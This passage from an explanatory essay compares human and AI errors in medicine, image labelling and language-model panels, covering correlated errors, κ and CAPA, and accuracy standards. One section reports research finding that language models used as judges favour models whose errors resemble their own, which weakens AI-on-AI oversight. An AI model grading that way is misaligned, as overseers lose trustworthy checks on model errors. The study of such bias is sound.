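| Knee scans (simulated machine) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.04 | 49% |
| Colorectal videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.36 | 69% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.01 | 86% |

In the knee study, the radiologists' errors were nearly independent of the machine's, perhaps because the machine was simulated, but when the two disagreed, the radiologists did no better than a coin toss at choosing the right answer. The endoscopists shared many more errors with their machine and still gained from using it. The largest gain came in the study where errors were independent and clinicians could tell which answer was right, though that study had only 288 readings.

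In all four failures, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' main problem was ignoring its good advice. In the knee study, radiologists kept their own wrong answer on 238 of the 284 readings where the machine was right. They gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one on only 21 of 223. The other three failures show the same pattern less strongly. Campagner and colleagues interpret the failures in almost the opposite way, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

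*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians that had a similar result. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Letting a formula decide

Researchers can also combine the answers statistically, without anyone having to decide whom to trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran five convolutional networks on the same images. They used images with known labels to fit a statistical model of how reliably each member of a pair's confidence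 indicated a correct answer. The model then used both members' answers and confidence to choose a label.

The correlation between a person's and a network's underlying confidence in the labels was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A mixed pair could therefore do better than two people or two networks, but only when the person and the network were about equally good. This is a harder test than doing better than each member alone. Steyvers and colleagues' formula, with the correlations they estimated, implies that a network is more useful than a second person only if its scores separate right labels from wrong ones at least 79% as well as the person's do, a threshold AlexNet sometimes missed.

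On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the formula used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical confusions, and 63.6% when it did neither. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives similar conditions for teams of people and language models: their errors must differ, and they must be right more often when they are more confident.

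*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and language models without using confidence ratings. The study used 2,133 written cases, 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and lists from five language models released in 2023 and 2024. Each diagnosis earned points for its place on a list (1 for first, 1/2 for second and so on), multiplied by a weight based on its source's accuracy on other cases. One physician and one model together did better than either alone.

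Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases on average, while the best model listed it in 66%. When a model missed it, a physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. This implies that physicians were about 30 percentage points less likely to find the right diagnosis in cases the model missed than in cases it got right. The errors overlapped substantially, but physicians could still correct many of the models' misses. There were also tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers were scattered while right ones accumulated points. The gains may be smaller in a real clinic, because editors selected the cases partly for their teaching value.

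### How many errors models share

A second model is cheaper than a physician, so many developers use one language model to check another. κ is not ideal for judging such a check, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement even though the difference would alert a user. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore extended it into a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

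1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Let p1 and p2 be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. With n options per question, chance agreement is p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)/(n − 1).
3. Put both values into the same formula as for κ.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, always put all their probability on one option, and are both wrong on 10.4% of questions. Their κ is 0.4 regardless of which wrong answers they choose. Their CAPA is 0.45 if they always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 0.25 if they do so a third of the time.

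Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. In a separate test, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. Accuracy explained only part of this preference, which remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

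Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

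Random choice is a low baseline, since exam writers pick wrong options that look tempting. Based on the student answers that Liu and colleagues collected, two students who both got a four-option question wrong would choose the same option about 43% of the time. Their students answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but 60% is well above both baselines.

These models are now old, but current ones also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each matched the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which is almost the same as κ when accuracies are this close. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures imply that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong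 about 60% of the time.

Wrong reference answers could explain much of this, just as wrong labels can for photographs. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes on 3% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59.

Frontier models and much weaker open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.07, but adding the weaker models did not produce the most accurate vote. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

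Adding models to a panel cannot help on questions that all of them miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so neither voting nor choosing the best model for each problem could score above 94.8%. The average correlation between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1% of problems. Pairwise measures can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is, though the gap is uncertain because it is based on only 17 shared failures.

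### A second model or a person?

The figures from Hossain and colleagues and from the medical cases allow a rough comparison between using a second model and using a person to check a model's work. Suppose the first model makes 80 errors on 1,000 items. The second model is equally accurate but repeats 60% of those errors. The person is 80% accurate, and is 30 percentage points less accurate on items the first model missed than on the others.

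| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 32 | 32 |
| Person | 42 | 162 |

The person catches more of the model's errors than the second model does, despite making two and a half times as many errors. But the person also questions far more right answers, and someone has to settle each disagreement. A person is the better check if missed errors do serious harm and further checks take little effort. The advantage disappears if the person is much less accurate than this or shares more of the model's errors.

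### Whether people can predict a model's failures

People rarely check everything a machine does. To decide which tasks to give it and which answers to inspect, they need to predict its failures. The best argument for human-like errors is that people can predict them, because they already know what other people find hard.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people form expectations about a language model's accuracy. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models.

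A model scored well if people would expect it to succeed where it was right and fail where it was wrong. The researchers gave wrong answers more weight to represent riskier uses. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, for a user who would rely on a model when more than 50% sure of its answer, but the lowest, 0.379, for a user who needed to be 99% sure.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people become overconfident in them. The evidence for that ranking is thin, since the best score at the 99% threshold was 0.392. But at that threshold, the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that people assign to the model on questions it gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that they would give the model a 62% chance of success on those questions. People would therefore have been too confident in all eight models on the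 questions they got wrong, at least after seeing only one response.

The volunteers in the study by Meding and colleagues did better. They chose, 81% of the time, the photograph that was easier for networks, but they were comparing two extreme cases side by side. Neither experiment tested whether human-like errors are easier to predict than other errors.

A machine's errors can also be unlike ours and still easy to predict. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which nobody expects to write a letter. In the paper's experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

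People who had seen more failures bid less, averaging $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Bids averaged $0.23 among people who saw failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 among those who saw failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns of failure were about equally easy to notice. That would fit the idea that people mind unpredictable errors more than errors a human wouldn't make, but the experiment measured willingness to pay, not whether people could predict the next failure.

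Human-like errors are easiest to manage when the checker has an advantage, such as more time, over people who would make the same errors. Mayo and colleagues found that people given 10 seconds to look recognised almost all of the pictures that hurried viewers missed. A checker with that much time could inspect the pictures that look hard and correct most of the errors, but one as rushed as those viewers would often make the same mistakes, even knowing which pictures to inspect.

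### Whether unfamiliar errors justify a stricter standard

Some people would want a machine to be more accurate than the person it replaces, because its errors are unfamiliar. The argument has four premises:

1. A machine's errors fall on different items from people's.
2. People cannot foresee those errors, and existing safeguards are designed for human ones.
3. A machine's errors therefore do more harm than the same number of human errors.
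4. Higher accuracy is a good way to make up for the extra harm.

Error consistency tests only the claim that the errors fall on different items. People may still be able to foresee the errors when κ is low, as the calculator shows. Whether the claim about harm holds depends on how people check the work.

Suppose a doctor and a machine each misread 50 of 1,000 scans, and reviewers recheck the 200 that look hardest and correct every error they find there. If 40 of the doctor's errors are on those scans, 10 remain. If the machine's errors are spread evenly over all the scans, reviewers catch only 10 and 40 remain. The machine would have to be about 98.75% accurate, instead of 95%, to leave only 10, so the argument for a stricter standard is sound under this kind of review.

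Now suppose that a second doctor, also 95% accurate, reads every scan. If two doctors have a κ of 0.43, they will both misread about 23 of the same scans. If the doctor and the machine have a κ of 0.2, they will both misread about 12 of the same scans. If someone settles the disagreements well, the machine's unfamiliar errors are now an advantage, and it could meet the same safety target with lower accuracy than the doctor it replaces.

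Even when a hospital rechecks only selected scans, higher accuracy may not be the best remedy for shared errors. The hospital could instead recheck some scans at random, or those on which a second reader disagrees, to find errors on scans that look easy.

κ also gives every error the same weight. A machine that makes half as many errors as a person does more harm if each error is three times as costly. Vafa and colleagues allow for costly errors by giving wrong answers more weight, but they use the same weight for every wrong answer. Zöller and colleagues did not examine whether the treatments that followed from a wrong diagnosis would hurt the patient. A hospital would need to estimate the harm from each type of error before it could set a sensible standard for accuracy.

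A model's κ with a person also doesn't measure the effect of many organisations using the same system. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the employers used one model, they would interview the same people and 75% would get none.

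Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every repeated rejection was an error. But an applicant misjudged by a shared model will meet the same mistake at every firm that uses it, whereas someone overlooked by one careless recruiter can try elsewhere. A stricter accuracy standard would mean that fewer people were misjudged, but those people would still have no second chance. They would get one only if some employers used a different model or a person whose errors fell on different applicants.
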